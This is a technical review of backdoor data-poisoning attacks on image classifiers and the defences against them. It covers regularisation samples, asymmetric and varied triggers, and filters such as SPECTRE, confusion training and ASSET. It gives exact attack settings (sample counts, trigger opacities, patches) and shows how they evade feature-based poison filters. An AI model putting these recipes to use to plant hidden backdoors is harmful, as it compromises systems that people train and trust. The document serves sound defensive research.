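| Lowest loss on triggered images, using the trigger only | 0 | 1.68 | 1.99 |
| Lowest loss on triggered images, using the trigger and the class shown | 0 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Without regularisation samples, the trigger predicts the label perfectly, so the network can fit triggered images without keeping any other information about them. With regularisation samples at η = 0.5, a network that discards the image content can't get its loss on triggered images below 1.68, while one that keeps it can reach 0.62. For example, the content of a triggered cat image narrows the possible labels from ten to two, "cat" and the target.

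The remaining loss of 0.62 comes from the attacker's random choices. The network cannot infer from the fact that an image shows a cat whether that image is a payload sample. To reduce the loss further, it has to memorise individual images, which requires still more detail about each one.

The figures change slightly if the attacker takes regularisation samples only from non-target classes, as the final version of the paper describes. Exactly 50% or 33% of the triggered images then carry the target label.

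This reasoning explains why the features of payload samples should contain more than the trigger, but it does not show that they should match the features of clean target-class images. In the first version, Qi and colleagues noted that a much smaller difference between the two groups remained, and they left open whether a poison-only attacker could remove it completely.

*Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* (Peng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) arrives at a similar labelling rule for a different reason. It aims to stop the network from being overconfident about triggered images, since several defences look for that overconfidence. The attack relabels each triggered image with a probability *p* that depends on the image. The paper shows that the expected probability of the target label is α + (1 − α)*p*, where α is the probability that the image belongs to the target class anyway. Setting α = 0.1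 and *p* = 0.5 gives the 55% above.

Peng and colleagues choose *p* so that the target class is only slightly ahead of the others, with a probability of at most 60%. They therefore relabel an image that looks nothing like the target class up to 60% of the time. Qi and colleagues instead use one ratio for all images, and they aim to hide the poison in the features. Peng and colleagues tested their attack against STRIP and Neural Cleanse, neither of which filters a dataset by its features.

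### How the regularisation samples differ from TaCT's

TaCT also adds triggered images with true labels, but it takes them from a few chosen classes and all its payload samples from a source class. Qi and colleagues draw both kinds of sample at random from the whole dataset, and their backdoor is meant to work on images of any class.

Under TaCT, the class shown and the trigger together fully determine the label. If the source class is dogs, a triggered dog always has the target label and a triggered image from a cover class never does. A network can therefore reach a loss of 0 with the rule "dog plus trigger means target", which is a little more complicated than the original shortcut but still simple. All the payload samples also share the same trigger and the same kind of object, so they can easily form a compact group. Under Qi and colleagues' rule, no combination of class and trigger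 determines the label, and the payload samples show objects of every kind. This difference may explain why TaCT's payload samples remained easier to separate, although Qi and colleagues did not test the explanation directly.

Regularisation samples are also hard to find by checking the data class by class. On CIFAR-10, 150 of them spread over nine classes come to about 17 in each class of 5,000, and their labels are correct. They help hide the payload but do not plant the backdoor, so Qi and colleagues do not count them as malicious when comparing attacks, though the attacker still has to place them in the dataset.

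Adding regularisation samples to another attack helps isolate their effect. M-Way, which a different team designed for federated learning in 2019, uses several separate pixels as triggers. Qi and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with 150 payload samples, and SPECTRE removed 64% of them. When they added regularisation samples, SPECTRE removed only 10% of the payload samples, and the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining rose from 2.4% to 62.5%. Without any defence, however, the regularisation samples lowered the ASR from 87.7% to 73.8%.

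### Asymmetric triggers

If only a fraction 1 − η of triggered training images have the target label, Qi and colleagues expect the attack success rate (ASR) to fall to about 1 − η. The first version of Adaptive-Blend used the same trigger in training and testing, with η = 0.5, and had an ASR of 53.9%.

At η = 2/3, the problem could be worse than estimated. A network that had learned the label probabilities exactly would give a cat image containing the trigger a two-thirds probability of being a cat and a one-third probability of being the target class. Because a classifier outputs the most likely class, it would classify every such image as a cat.

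Qi and colleagues' solution is to use asymmetric triggers, with a weak or partial trigger in the training data and the full-strength trigger at test time. The weak trigger makes poisoned training images harder to distinguish from clean ones in the network's feature space, and the full-strength trigger gives the network more evidence for the target class than any regularisation sample did.

In 2017, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* had already introduced the idea of weakening the trigger in training, to keep people from noticing the pattern in the poisoned images. The paper blends a pattern *k* into an image *x* by computing α · *k* + (1 − α) · *x* for each pixel, where α is the opacity, and uses a lower α for training than for testing.

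In one experiment, the researchers blended a random pattern at 10% opacity into 577 images and added them to a large face-recognition dataset. At test time, the ASR was 28.0% with the pattern at 10% opacity, 85.9% at 20% and 99.9% at 50%. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target class a probability above 0.85. Every poisoned image carried the target label, so stronger test triggers were already useful without regularisation samples.

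Qi and colleagues used the same technique to make up for the attack success rate (ASR) lost by adding regularisation samples. In their first version, raising the trigger's opacity from 20% in training to 25% in testing was enough to lift Adaptive-Blend's ASR above 80%. However, the more conspicuous trigger makes a defence that screens inputs at test time more likely to reject the image.

### Diversified triggers

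The attacker can also vary the trigger from one training image to the next and combine the variants at test time, as Hayase and colleagues did in their three-pixel attack in 2021. Qi and colleagues expected this variation to scatter the payload samples in feature space, because the samples no longer share one fixed pattern.

By the same reasoning as for the three-pixel attack, four triggers that shift the features by equal amounts in four unrelated directions would double the shift needed for spectral signatures to detect the poison. The directions are unlikely to be completely unrelated in a trained network, so the real increase is probably smaller.

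Combining triggers also raises the ASR. Suppose, for example, a network trained with η = 2/3 assigns a clean cat image odds of 1 to 1,000 of being the target class rather than a cat. Adding one patch raises the odds to 1 to 2, in line with the training labels, so the patch multiplies them by 500. If a second patch multiplies them by 500 again, the odds become 250 to 1 and the network predicts the target class.

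Real networks may not combine patches this neatly, since no training image carries two. But the final layer adds up the evidence for each class, so two patches can plausibly succeed where one fails. Peng and colleagues, who also combine several triggers, give a more cautious estimate. If each trigger independently produces the target label with probability 1/3, two together produce it with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 56%, which still makes the target the most likely class.

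### The two attacks as published

On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues use the following settings. The victim trains the network in the standard way on the resulting dataset.

| | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Payload samples | 150 | 150 |
| Regularisation samples | 150 | 300 |
| Conservatism ratio η | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Share of the training set altered | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Trigger in each training image | a random part of one picture, at 20% opacity | one of four small patches, at 20% to 50% opacity |
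| Trigger in each test image | the whole picture | two patches, at higher opacity |

Adaptive-Blend uses a picture of Hello Kitty, which the 2017 paper also used, as its trigger. The attack divides the picture into a grid of 16 squares and blends a random 8 of them into each of the 300 training images it alters. There are 12,870 possible selections, so almost every altered image carries a different version of the trigger. Each altered pixel is one-fifth trigger and four-fifths original image. The plain blended attack uses the same picture, so comparing the two shows what the adaptive changes add.

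Adaptive-Patch uses patch triggers, which normally produce the clearest latent separation. An ordinary patch is too small to divide into useful pieces, so Qi and colleagues use four different patches, including the Firefox logo. Each poisoned training image gets one patch, chosen at random. Adaptive-Patch has a higher conservatism ratio than Adaptive-Blend, with two regularisation samples for every payload sample instead of one.

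Qi and colleagues changed these settings for other datasets. On GTSRB, they raised Adaptive-Patch's payload samples to 0.5% of the dataset and its regularisation samples to 1%, and chose a different pair of patches for testing, because the classes are unequal in size and the victim's data augmentation rotates the images. On Imagenette, whose images are much larger, the Hello Kitty picture was too weak a trigger, so they replaced it with random noise, blended at 15% opacity in training and 20% in testing. For Adaptive-Patch, they replaced the faint training patches with fully opaque ones and used payload samples equal to 1% of the dataset and regularisation samples equal to 2%. A poison-only attacker must choose the training triggers and sample counts before the victim trains the network, but can still adjust the test triggers afterwards.

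## Which filters Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch broke, and under what conditions

Qi and colleagues ran their main experiment on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20. Every attack used 150 payload samples, and the results are averages of three runs. They compared their two attacks with six ordinary ones: a plain patch, a plain blended picture, TaCT, two attacks that make a different trigger for each image, and a clean-label attack, which adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class.

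Each cell below gives the share of payload samples that a filter removed, followed by the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining.

| Filter | Plain blended | Adaptive-Blend | Plain patch | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ASR only) | 89.0% | 76.5% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 53.8%, 58.6% | 13.3%, 62.0% | 98.0%, 1.3% | 10.0%, 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0.0%, 87.8% | 0.0%, 76.0% | 100%, 1.1% | 0.0%, 97.5% |
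| SCAn | 0.0%, 87.8% | 0.0%, 78.2% | 99.1%, 1.0% | 0.0%, 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4%, 5.7% | 6.9%, 69.0% | 100%, 0.8% | 0.0%, 94.8% |

Clean accuracy was 91.6% with Adaptive-Blend and 91.5% with Adaptive-Patch, compared with 92.0% for a network trained on clean data.

SPECTRE's failure against the two adaptive attacks is the most important result. Against each of the six ordinary attacks, SPECTRE removed at least 96.4% of the payload samples, and the ASR after retraining never exceeded 7.7%. It deletes 225 images from the class it rates most suspicious. Deleting 225 images at random from the target class would catch about seven of the 150 payload samples. SPECTRE caught about ten per run for Adaptive-Blend and none in any run for Adaptive-Patch. Catching none suggests that it picked the wrong class, because even a useless ranking of the right class should have caught a few by luck. A ranking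 that placed the payload samples near the centre of the class could also explain it.

The other three rows are weaker evidence for the adaptive design because those filters were already unreliable with so few payload samples. Qi and colleagues count a filter as defeated if the ASR stays above 20% after retraining. By that standard, activation clustering had already failed against five of the six ordinary attacks, spectral signatures against four and SCAn against three. Activation clustering and SCAn removed no poison from the plain blended attack, so they could not have done worse against Adaptive-Blend. The evidence is clearer for Adaptive-Patch because all four filters had stopped the plain patch attack.

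### How much separation remained

To measure the separation directly, Qi and colleagues computed the silhouette score of the target class's features. For one image, the score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the image's average distance to the other members of its own group and *b* is its average distance to the members of the other group. The two groups here are the payload samples and the clean images. The score is close to 0 when the groups overlap and negative for an image that lies nearer to the other group than to its own.

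Adaptive-Blend scored 0.107 and Adaptive-Patch 0.086, while all six ordinary attacks scored above 0.25. A score of 0.107 means an image is about 11% closer to its own group than to the other, compared with 47% for the plain patch, which scored 0.474. The class contains about 33 clean images for every payload sample, so the class average mostly reflects where the clean images lie. A small cluster of payload samples inside a wide cloud of clean ones could therefore score low and still be detectable.

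In a second test, Qi and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the best straight boundary between two groups, on the features and the true labels "poisoned" and "clean". No defender has these labels. They plotted each image's distance from the boundary and found that the two groups lay well apart for the plain blended and patch attacks, and much closer together for the adaptive attacks, though a difference remained.

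Some of that remaining difference may come from the test itself. With 64 feature entries and only 150 payload samples, a classifier can find a direction that separates the groups partly by chance. The researchers appear to have measured the gap on the same images they used to fit the boundary, which would make even two groups drawn from the same distribution appear about 0.7 standard deviations apart along the best-fitting direction. A test on held-out payload samples would show how much of the difference is real.

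### What each part of the design contributes

Adaptive-Blend combines regularisation samples with triggers that are partial in training and complete at test time. Qi and colleagues removed each of these components in turn and ran SPECTRE on the result. They compared these variants with the plain blended attack, which has neither component.

| Version of the attack | ASR without defence | Poison removed by SPECTRE | ASR after retraining |
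|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Partial triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Regularisation samples only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Both | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

Regularisation samples hide the poison more than partial triggers do, but they reduce the attack's success rate (ASR) by over a third. Adding partial triggers recovers much of that loss and hides the poison a little better. Without regularisation samples, about 49 payload samples survived SPECTRE, yet the ASR after retraining was only 9.1%. Fifty images with the complete trigger had given an ASR of 69.7%, so an image with half the trigger contributes much less to the backdoor.

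Qi and colleagues also kept the 150 payload samples fixed and varied the number of regularisation samples.

| Regularisation samples | ASR without defence | Poison removed by SPECTRE | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| 250 | 70.4% | 0.0% | 68.5% |
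| 300 | 65.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| 350 | 60.9% | 0.0% | 68.7% |
| 400 | 58.0% | 0.0% | 64.0% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

Concealment improves until there are about 200 regularisation samples. After that SPECTRE already misses everything, and each further sample only weakens the backdoor.

The lower rows also show how much the results vary by chance. With 200 or more regularisation samples, SPECTRE deleted only clean images, so the retrained network saw the same poisoned images as the undefended one. The attack should succeed about equally often on both, but its success rates differ by up to eight points in either direction. Differences of that size elsewhere in these tables therefore mean little, but the fall in SPECTRE's removal rate from 67.3% to zero is far too large to be chance.

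### Too little poison and too much

The attacks work only when the number of payload samples is within a certain range, and the backdoor fails when there are too few. Qi and colleagues ran both attacks with fewer payload samples, keeping the ratio of regularisation to payload samples the same.

| Payload samples | Adaptive-Blend: ASR | Adaptive-Blend: removed by SPECTRE | Adaptive-Patch: ASR | Adaptive-Patch: removed by SPECTRE |
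|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.1% | 2.0% | 75.1% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 58.2% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 97.5% | 0.0% |

Both attacks became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues raised the payload to 1,000 samples. They explain that so many copies make the trigger statistically prominent, and the network then learns a strong signal for it despite the regularisation samples. The larger share of poison in the target class would also help filters even if the network's features stayed the same. With 1,000 payload samples, poison makes up about 17% of the class instead of 2.9%, so a gap of a given size between clean and poisoned features adds five times as much variance for a filter to find.

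An earlier design had a lower limit. In the first version of their paper, released in May 2022, Qi and colleagues tested Adaptive-Blend with 250 payload samples, 250 regularisation samples and the complete trigger in every poisoned image. They reported that SPECTRE removed 94.0%, 94.8% and 96.4% of the payload samples in three runs, and that the ASR fell from about 54% to below 4%. The final version, released in March 2023, includes a test with regularisation samples but no partial triggers. This is almost the same attack with 150 payload samples, and SPECTRE removed only 28.0% of them. If nothing else changed between the two tests, the 100 extra payload samples explain why SPECTRE worked in the first and mostly failed in the second.

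Results near this limit can vary widely between runs, as they did for the first version of Adaptive-Patch, then called Adaptive-K, which also used 250 payload samples. SPECTRE removed 67.6% of these samples in one run and none in the other two. The ASR after retraining was 17.3%, 98.0% and 99.5%, so an average over the three runs would not represent any of them.

### Whether the comparison with ordinary attacks is fair

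The adaptive attacks alter more images than Qi and colleagues' count suggests, because it covers only payload samples. With regularisation samples included, Adaptive-Blend alters 300 images and Adaptive-Patch 450. Most of the ordinary attacks alter 150, though TaCT also alters 300 when its cover samples are included. The extra images do not explain why SPECTRE failed against Adaptive-Blend, since it removed 98.7% of the poisoned images in a plain blended attack that also used 300.

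That control does not match Adaptive-Patch's total of 450 altered images, but the smaller attacks in the table above help with the comparison. Adaptive-Patch with 50 payload samples alters 150 images. It had an ASR of 75.1%, and SPECTRE found three of the 50 payload samples. Adaptive-Blend would do worse with 150 altered images, since it would have 75 payload samples and an ASR somewhere between 18% and 58%. An attacker limited to 150 images would therefore lose much of the ASR by hiding a blended trigger, although SPECTRE would defeat the plain version.

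Another objection is that the adaptive attacks use weaker and more varied triggers than the ordinary ones, and that the triggers alone might defeat the filters. In the first version of the paper, Qi and colleagues tested this directly by running an attack with the same four patches as Adaptive-Patch, the same two patches at test time and the same 250 payload samples, but no regularisation samples. The table gives the range of poison removed over three runs.

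| Filter | Four patches only | Four patches with regularisation samples |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 78.0–86.8% | 9.6–12.8% |
| Activation clustering | 76.8–92.8% | 38.8–48.4% |
| SCAn | 88.4–91.6% | 0–2.8% |
| SPECTRE | 99.2% in every run | 0–67.6% |

Varying the triggers alone did not hide the poison from any filter. Activation clustering caught 39% to 48% of Adaptive-Patch's payload, but its deletion rule in that version also discarded about 37% of the clean data, so the catch rate overstates how well it worked.

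The M-Way attack, which uses several separate pixels, gave a similar result in the final version. Regularisation samples raised the ASR from 4.7% to 66.6% after filtering with spectral signatures, and from 3.3% to 73.8% after filtering with SCAn. Activation clustering removed nothing in either case.

The choice of trigger still matters a great deal. In the first version, Qi and colleagues added regularisation samples to an ordinary patch attack and kept the patch fully opaque in both training and testing. SPECTRE removed 97.6% of the payload. It removed 93.2% when the trigger was a faint watermark and 69.7% when it was four single pixels. Spectral signatures, the oldest filter, removed only 15.1%, 43.9% and 23.7% for the same three triggers. Regularisation samples were enough to make spectral signatures miss most of the payload, but evading SPECTRE also required the right triggers and a small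 payload.

Poor tuning of the filters is unlikely to explain the failures in the main table. Qi and colleagues gave spectral signatures and SPECTRE the number of payload samples and reported the better of two results for each filter, as in the TaCT tests.

### Other networks and datasets

The results vary more when the network or the dataset changes. The table shows the average share of payload samples that each filter removed in the first version's tests, which all used the earlier forms of the two attacks. The number after each network is the length of its feature vector.

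| Setting | Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 (64) | Adaptive-Blend | 61.3% | 0% | 0% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 (64) | Adaptive-Patch | 11.3% | 43.1% | 0.9% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 (512) | Adaptive-Blend | 66.7% | 0% | 23.7% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 (512) | Adaptive-Patch | 63.6% | 0% | 0% | 49.6% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 (1,280) | Adaptive-Blend | 13.5% | 0% | 0% | 10.3% |
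| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 (1,280) | Adaptive-Patch | 6.3% | 0% | 25.6% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | Adaptive-Blend | 61.1% | 0% | 28.3% | 0% |
| GTSRB | Adaptive-Patch | 74.4% | 0% | 35.6% | 0% |

SPECTRE caught nearly all of Adaptive-Blend's payload in ResNet-20 and none of it in VGG-16, although the poisoned images were made in the same way. VGG-16's longer feature vector may be part of the reason, because it makes the clean covariance harder to estimate from one class. Vector length can't explain everything, since SPECTRE did best against Adaptive-Patch on MobileNet-V2, which has the longest vector.

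On VGG-16, spectral signatures removed about two thirds of the payload but disabled neither backdoor. Adaptive-Blend's ASR fell from 53.6% to 29.0%, and Adaptive-Patch's from 94.6% to 82.0%. On MobileNet-V2, no filter brought the ASR of either attack below 41%.

On GTSRB, SPECTRE removed none of the adaptive poison in the final version's tests, but it also removed none from three ordinary attacks, including TaCT and the plain blended attack, so its failure is not evidence that the adaptive design helped. Spectral signatures removed most of the adaptive poison on GTSRB but also discarded about a quarter of the clean data.

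On Imagenette, activation clustering and SCAn already missed the plain blended poison, so only SPECTRE, which caught it, is an informative test of Adaptive-Blend.

Later work often leaves these conditions out. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) cites Adaptive-Blend as an attack that bypasses both spectral signatures and activation clustering. The tests above support this for activation clustering, which removed none of Adaptive-Blend's payload in any of them. Whether the attack bypasses spectral signatures depends on the network and on the version of the attack.

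*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines the two filters into one detector for medical images but tests it only on ordinary poison, and states that the results do not establish how it would perform against poison designed to evade detection. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, neither filter removed more than 13.3% of either attack's payload, so a combined detector would have had few correct detections to draw on.

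### Defences that do not filter by features

Qi and colleagues also tested defences that do not rely on latent separability, and the attacks did less well against them. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger for each class and can repair a network by training it to ignore the reconstructed pattern. In the paper's first version, this repair reduced Adaptive-Patch's ASR to between 1.6% and 3.9% in all three runs. Adaptive-Blend's ASR fell from about 54% to 27.4%, 48.8% and 1.3%. Xia and colleagues' feature-matching attack had also failed to hide a patch trigger from Neural Cleanse.

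In the final version, neural attention distillation also weakened some variants of the attacks. This defence fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network on a few clean images, then trains the original to respond to the same parts of each image as the copy. Both defences need clean data, and they repair a trained network instead of cleaning the dataset.

Fine-pruning, which switches off neurons that barely activate on clean images, worked poorly. Qi and colleagues pruned until clean accuracy had dropped by 10 points, but Adaptive-Patch still had an attack success rate of 63% to 85%. Adaptive-Blend's rate fell to 20.9% in one run but was near 62% in the other two, higher than without the defence.

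Anti-backdoor learning assumes that a network fits triggered images unusually quickly. It sets aside the 500 training images with the lowest loss early on as suspected poison, and later trains the network to forget them. Almost no payload samples were among those 500. Regularisation samples pair the same trigger with many different labels, which makes the payload hard to fit, so its loss falls slowly.

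STRIP, which flags images whose predictions stay confident when they are blended with others, gave a more mixed result. Qi and colleagues set it to wrongly reject 10% of clean images. On the training set, it removed at most 1.6% of Adaptive-Blend's payload and between 5.6% and 14.0% of Adaptive-Patch's, about what deleting images at random would achieve.

When STRIP was used on incoming images after deployment, it caught every input with Adaptive-Patch's two test-time patches. The stronger test-time trigger restores the attack success rate, but it also restores the network's confidence, which STRIP measures. The attacker can choose fainter patches at test time and accept a lower success rate, as the next table shows.

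| Test-time trigger | ASR | Caught by STRIP | Caught by STRIP when the attack had no regularisation samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opaque patches | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| The same two patches, fainter | 74.9% | 53.9% | 100% |
| A different, still fainter pair | 59.5% | 6.2% | 84.8% |
| Blended picture (Adaptive-Blend) | 53.9% | 1.2% | 26.8% |

The first version of Adaptive-Blend used the same trigger in training and testing. When its triggered inputs were blended with other images, the network's predictions were less confident than they were for blended clean images, so STRIP scored the triggered inputs as less suspicious. The final version uses the complete trigger at test time, which gives the network more evidence than any poisoned training image did, so STRIP should catch it more easily.

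## Detectors that change the training to expose poison, from 2022

Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch defeat filters that use the features of a network trained in the standard way, but a defender who holds the dataset can train the network differently. Qi, Xie and colleagues, largely the same team that designed the two attacks, argue in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) that the defender should choose a training procedure that makes poisoned examples stand out.

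### Waiting for a signature or forcing one

Qi and colleagues call the usual procedure post-hoc. The defender trains the first network normally, then looks for a property of that network, such as its features, that distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones. The defender cannot control how strong this property is. It may be weak because there is little poison, because the attacker has suppressed it, or because the dataset or network does not produce it.

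The separation between Adaptive-Blend's poisoned images and clean ones depends heavily on the network. When Qi and colleagues plotted the features, the two groups were much further apart in a standard ResNet-18 (11.2 million parameters) than in the ResNet-20 from their original tests (270,000 parameters).

They call the alternative proactive and state the difference as two optimisation problems. A post-hoc defender searches for the decision rule that catches the most poison while keeping false positives under a fixed limit. A proactive defender also searches over training procedures. Ordinary training is one of those procedures, so the best proactive detector can't be worse than the best post-hoc one.

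This result is correct but weak, because it compares the best possible detectors, and a defender can't find either of them without already knowing which examples are poisoned. The case for proactive detection therefore depends on finding a training procedure that works in experiments.

Qi and colleagues say the defender has a "home field" advantage because the attacker must finalise the poisoned data first and can't interfere with anything the defender does afterwards. In their threat model, the attacker may know the network design, the training algorithm and the likely defences, so this advantage doesn't depend on secrecy.

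### Confusion training step by step

Their proactive detector, confusion training, damages a network's ability to recognise ordinary classes but leaves the trigger rule intact. The defender needs a small set of clean images and trains the network on them with random wrong labels. This penalises the network for using the features of a cat to predict "cat". The clean images don't contain the trigger, so the network isn't penalised for using it to predict the target class. The defender then suspects the examples whose given labels the network still predicts.

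The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way. This network is the starting point, and it also predicts labels for the clean images, so the defender doesn't have to label them.
2. Take one batch of suspect examples and one batch of clean images. Give each clean image a random label other than its predicted one.
3. Update the network to lower [ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) · ℓ(clean batch)] / λ, where ℓ is the classification loss. With λ = 20, the mislabelled clean images make up 95% of the weight.
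4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 6,000 updates. Then rank the dataset by loss, keep the examples with the lowest loss, and start again from step 1 with only those. There are six rounds, and the training set shrinks to 1/2, 1/5, 1/25, 1/50 and finally 1/100 of the dataset.
5. Look for the target class. In each class, separate the examples that the network fits from those it doesn't, and flag the class if two normal distributions describe their features much better than one.
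6. In the flagged classes, delete every example whose label matches the network's prediction.

The random labels change at every update. If they stayed fixed, the network would eventually memorise them along with the whole suspect dataset, and step 6 would flag everything. Leaving out the correct label pushes the network's accuracy on clean images below chance, which keeps false positives low.

The shrinking dataset concentrates the poison. In CIFAR-10, 150 payload samples are 0.3% of the data at the start. The last round uses only 500 images, so if all the payload samples remain, they make up 30%.

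### Results on the attacks that suppress separation

Qi and colleagues tested confusion training with a ResNet-18 and 2,000 clean images. The table compares it with SPECTRE, the filter that whitens a class's features using robust statistics. The results are averages of three runs.

| Dataset and attack | ASR without defence | Payload removed by confusion training | Clean data removed | ASR after retraining | Payload removed by SPECTRE | ASR after retraining |
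|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TaCT | 99.6% | 100% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 100% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | 84.8% | 96.2% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 90.2% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Patch | 100% | 96.0% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 77.8% | 1.1% |
| GTSRB, TaCT | 99.8% | 98.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 0% | 100% |
| GTSRB, Adaptive-Blend | 93.9% | 98.3% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0% | 93.4% |
| GTSRB, Adaptive-Patch | 53.4% | 94.2% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0% | 52.8% |

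Confusion training stopped every attack. SPECTRE did too on CIFAR-10, although in the original tests it had removed only 6.9% of Adaptive-Blend's payload and none of Adaptive-Patch's. The later tests switched to a ResNet-18 and had SPECTRE delete images from the five most suspicious classes instead of one, so it was less likely to miss the target class. The case for confusion training is much stronger on GTSRB, where SPECTRE removed nothing. SPECTRE was also given the true number of payload samples, which confusion training doesn't need.

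Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, confusion training removed at least 94.2% of the payload and at most 3.5% of the clean data. With no poison present, it removed 2.2% of CIFAR-10 and 3.3% of GTSRB. When Qi and colleagues varied the poison rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.1% to 10%, it caught nearly all the poison from most attacks. It did somewhat worse against the adaptive attacks at 0.1%, and against Adaptive-Patch at high rates.

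### What regularisation samples do to confusion training

Regularisation samples hide the payload by making an ordinary network use the content of each triggered image as well as the trigger. Confusion training makes that content much less useful. If it worked perfectly, the network could respond only to the trigger, so it would predict the most common label among triggered images for all of them. At the conservatism ratios of both adaptive attacks, that label is still the target class, so the network would fit every payload sample and misclassify the regularisation samples. If the regularisation samples come only from the other nine classes, the target stops being the most common label only when more than nine in ten triggered images keep their true labels.

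The main tests use one ratio for each attack and dataset, so this is an inference from the labelling rule. It also simplifies what the network can learn. The clean images with random labels carry no trigger, so the network could keep using image content whenever the trigger is present. This may be why the removal rate on CIFAR-10 was 96% for the two adaptive attacks and 100% for the plain patch and blended attacks.

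Regularisation samples can help the defender after filtering. Confusion training deletes examples only from the classes it flags, so most regularisation samples probably stay in the dataset. These contain the trigger but have correct labels, and once most payload samples are removed, they outnumber those that remain. In one test, about 24 of Adaptive-Patch's 150 payload samples survived filtering, but the ASR after retraining was only 0.6%.

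Qi and colleagues list regularisation samples equal to 0.6% of CIFAR-10 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.3% for Adaptive-Patch, the reverse of the rates in the published attacks. Either they changed the attacks or two rows of their table are swapped.

### Clean images, computing time and choice of network

Confusion training deletes more good data when it has fewer clean images to work with. When Qi and colleagues cut the clean set from 2,000 images to 250, it still removed all of TaCT's payload, 92.7% of Adaptive-Blend's and 84.3% of Adaptive-Patch's. But it also removed between 16.8% and 21.4% of the clean data, and would have removed 12.5% of a dataset with no poison. A smaller set represents the clean data less well, so the network keeps fitting many of the clean images. The retrained models were still about 92% accurate, compared with about 94% without a defence, and the ASR for these three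 attacks stayed at or below 2.1%.

The procedure takes only about twice as long as one ordinary training run, because the later rounds use little data. It took 150 minutes on CIFAR-10 with a single graphics processor, compared with 77 for spectral signatures.

The method gave stable results on ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 but often failed on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, even after Qi and colleagues had tuned the settings for each. They suggest that it needs a network that is easy to train.

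This limits only the network that does the filtering. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training images, Qi and colleagues filtered with a ResNet-18 and then trained a much larger vision transformer on what remained. The transformer reached about 81% accuracy with an ASR of 0%. The filter had removed at least 99.5% of the poison and 0.1% of the clean images, but all three attacks in this test were ordinary.

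### Attacks aimed at confusion training

Confusion training relies on a network being able to learn the backdoor even when it can no longer recognize the ordinary classes. Qi and colleagues chose two existing attacks to try to prevent this.

In an all-to-all attack, a triggered image from class *i* gets the label *i* + 1. The network can't predict this label without recognising the class, an ability that confusion training destroys. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, confusion training still removed 86.6% of the poison and 2.2% of the clean data, and the attack success rate after retraining was 5.7%. Qi and colleagues suggest that triggered images always lie outside the clean distribution, so the network can still fit them separately.

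The other attack uses image rotation as its trigger, which adds no foreign pattern for the network to learn. Confusion training removed 83.6% of the poisoned data and 2.8% of the clean data, and the attack success rate fell to 7.2%.

Both attacks failed, but their removal rates are lower than any in the main tests, so the two ideas reveal real weaknesses. Neither attack was tuned against the detector. Qi and colleagues say that stronger adaptive attacks may exist and that their method comes with no guarantee.

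### ASSET

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, also use a small clean set, but they do not scramble its labels. Their detector takes two opposing steps in turn:

1. Lower a loss on a batch of clean images.
2. Raise the same loss on a batch of suspect data.

Most of the suspect images are clean and come from the same distribution as the clean set, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. The poisoned images go through only the second step, so their loss rises and they separate from the rest.

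The loss is the variance of the network's scores for the *k* classes:

*L* = (1/*k*) · Σᵢ (*fᵢ* − *f̄*)²

Here *fᵢ* is the score for class *i* before the network converts scores to probabilities, and *f̄* is the average score. The loss is 0 when every class has the same score. The loss uses no labels, so the method also works on unlabelled data. When the suspect data does have labels, Pan and colleagues raise the ordinary classification loss in step 2 instead, because this gives good results sooner.

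They justify the approach with a classic result in statistics that if poisoned and clean images never overlap, some detector can tell them apart without error. The result doesn't show that training will find this detector. It also doesn't cover label-only attacks like the one Dey and Islam studied, because the images in those attacks are clean.

The two steps alone fail in two situations. If there is very little poison, step 2 mostly acts on clean images. At a poison rate of 0.05%, for example, only about one in 16 batches of 128 images contains any poison. If the network learns the poison slowly, the detector has to train for so long that it memorises both datasets, and the clean suspect images end up with high losses too.

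Pan and colleagues therefore add an inner loop that picks out the likeliest poison in each batch, so that step 2 acts only on those images:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way and use it to process both batches.
2. Train a very small network on its outputs to score clean images near 0 and suspect ones near 1. Clean images get pushed both ways and end up with unsure scores, while poisoned ones move towards 1.
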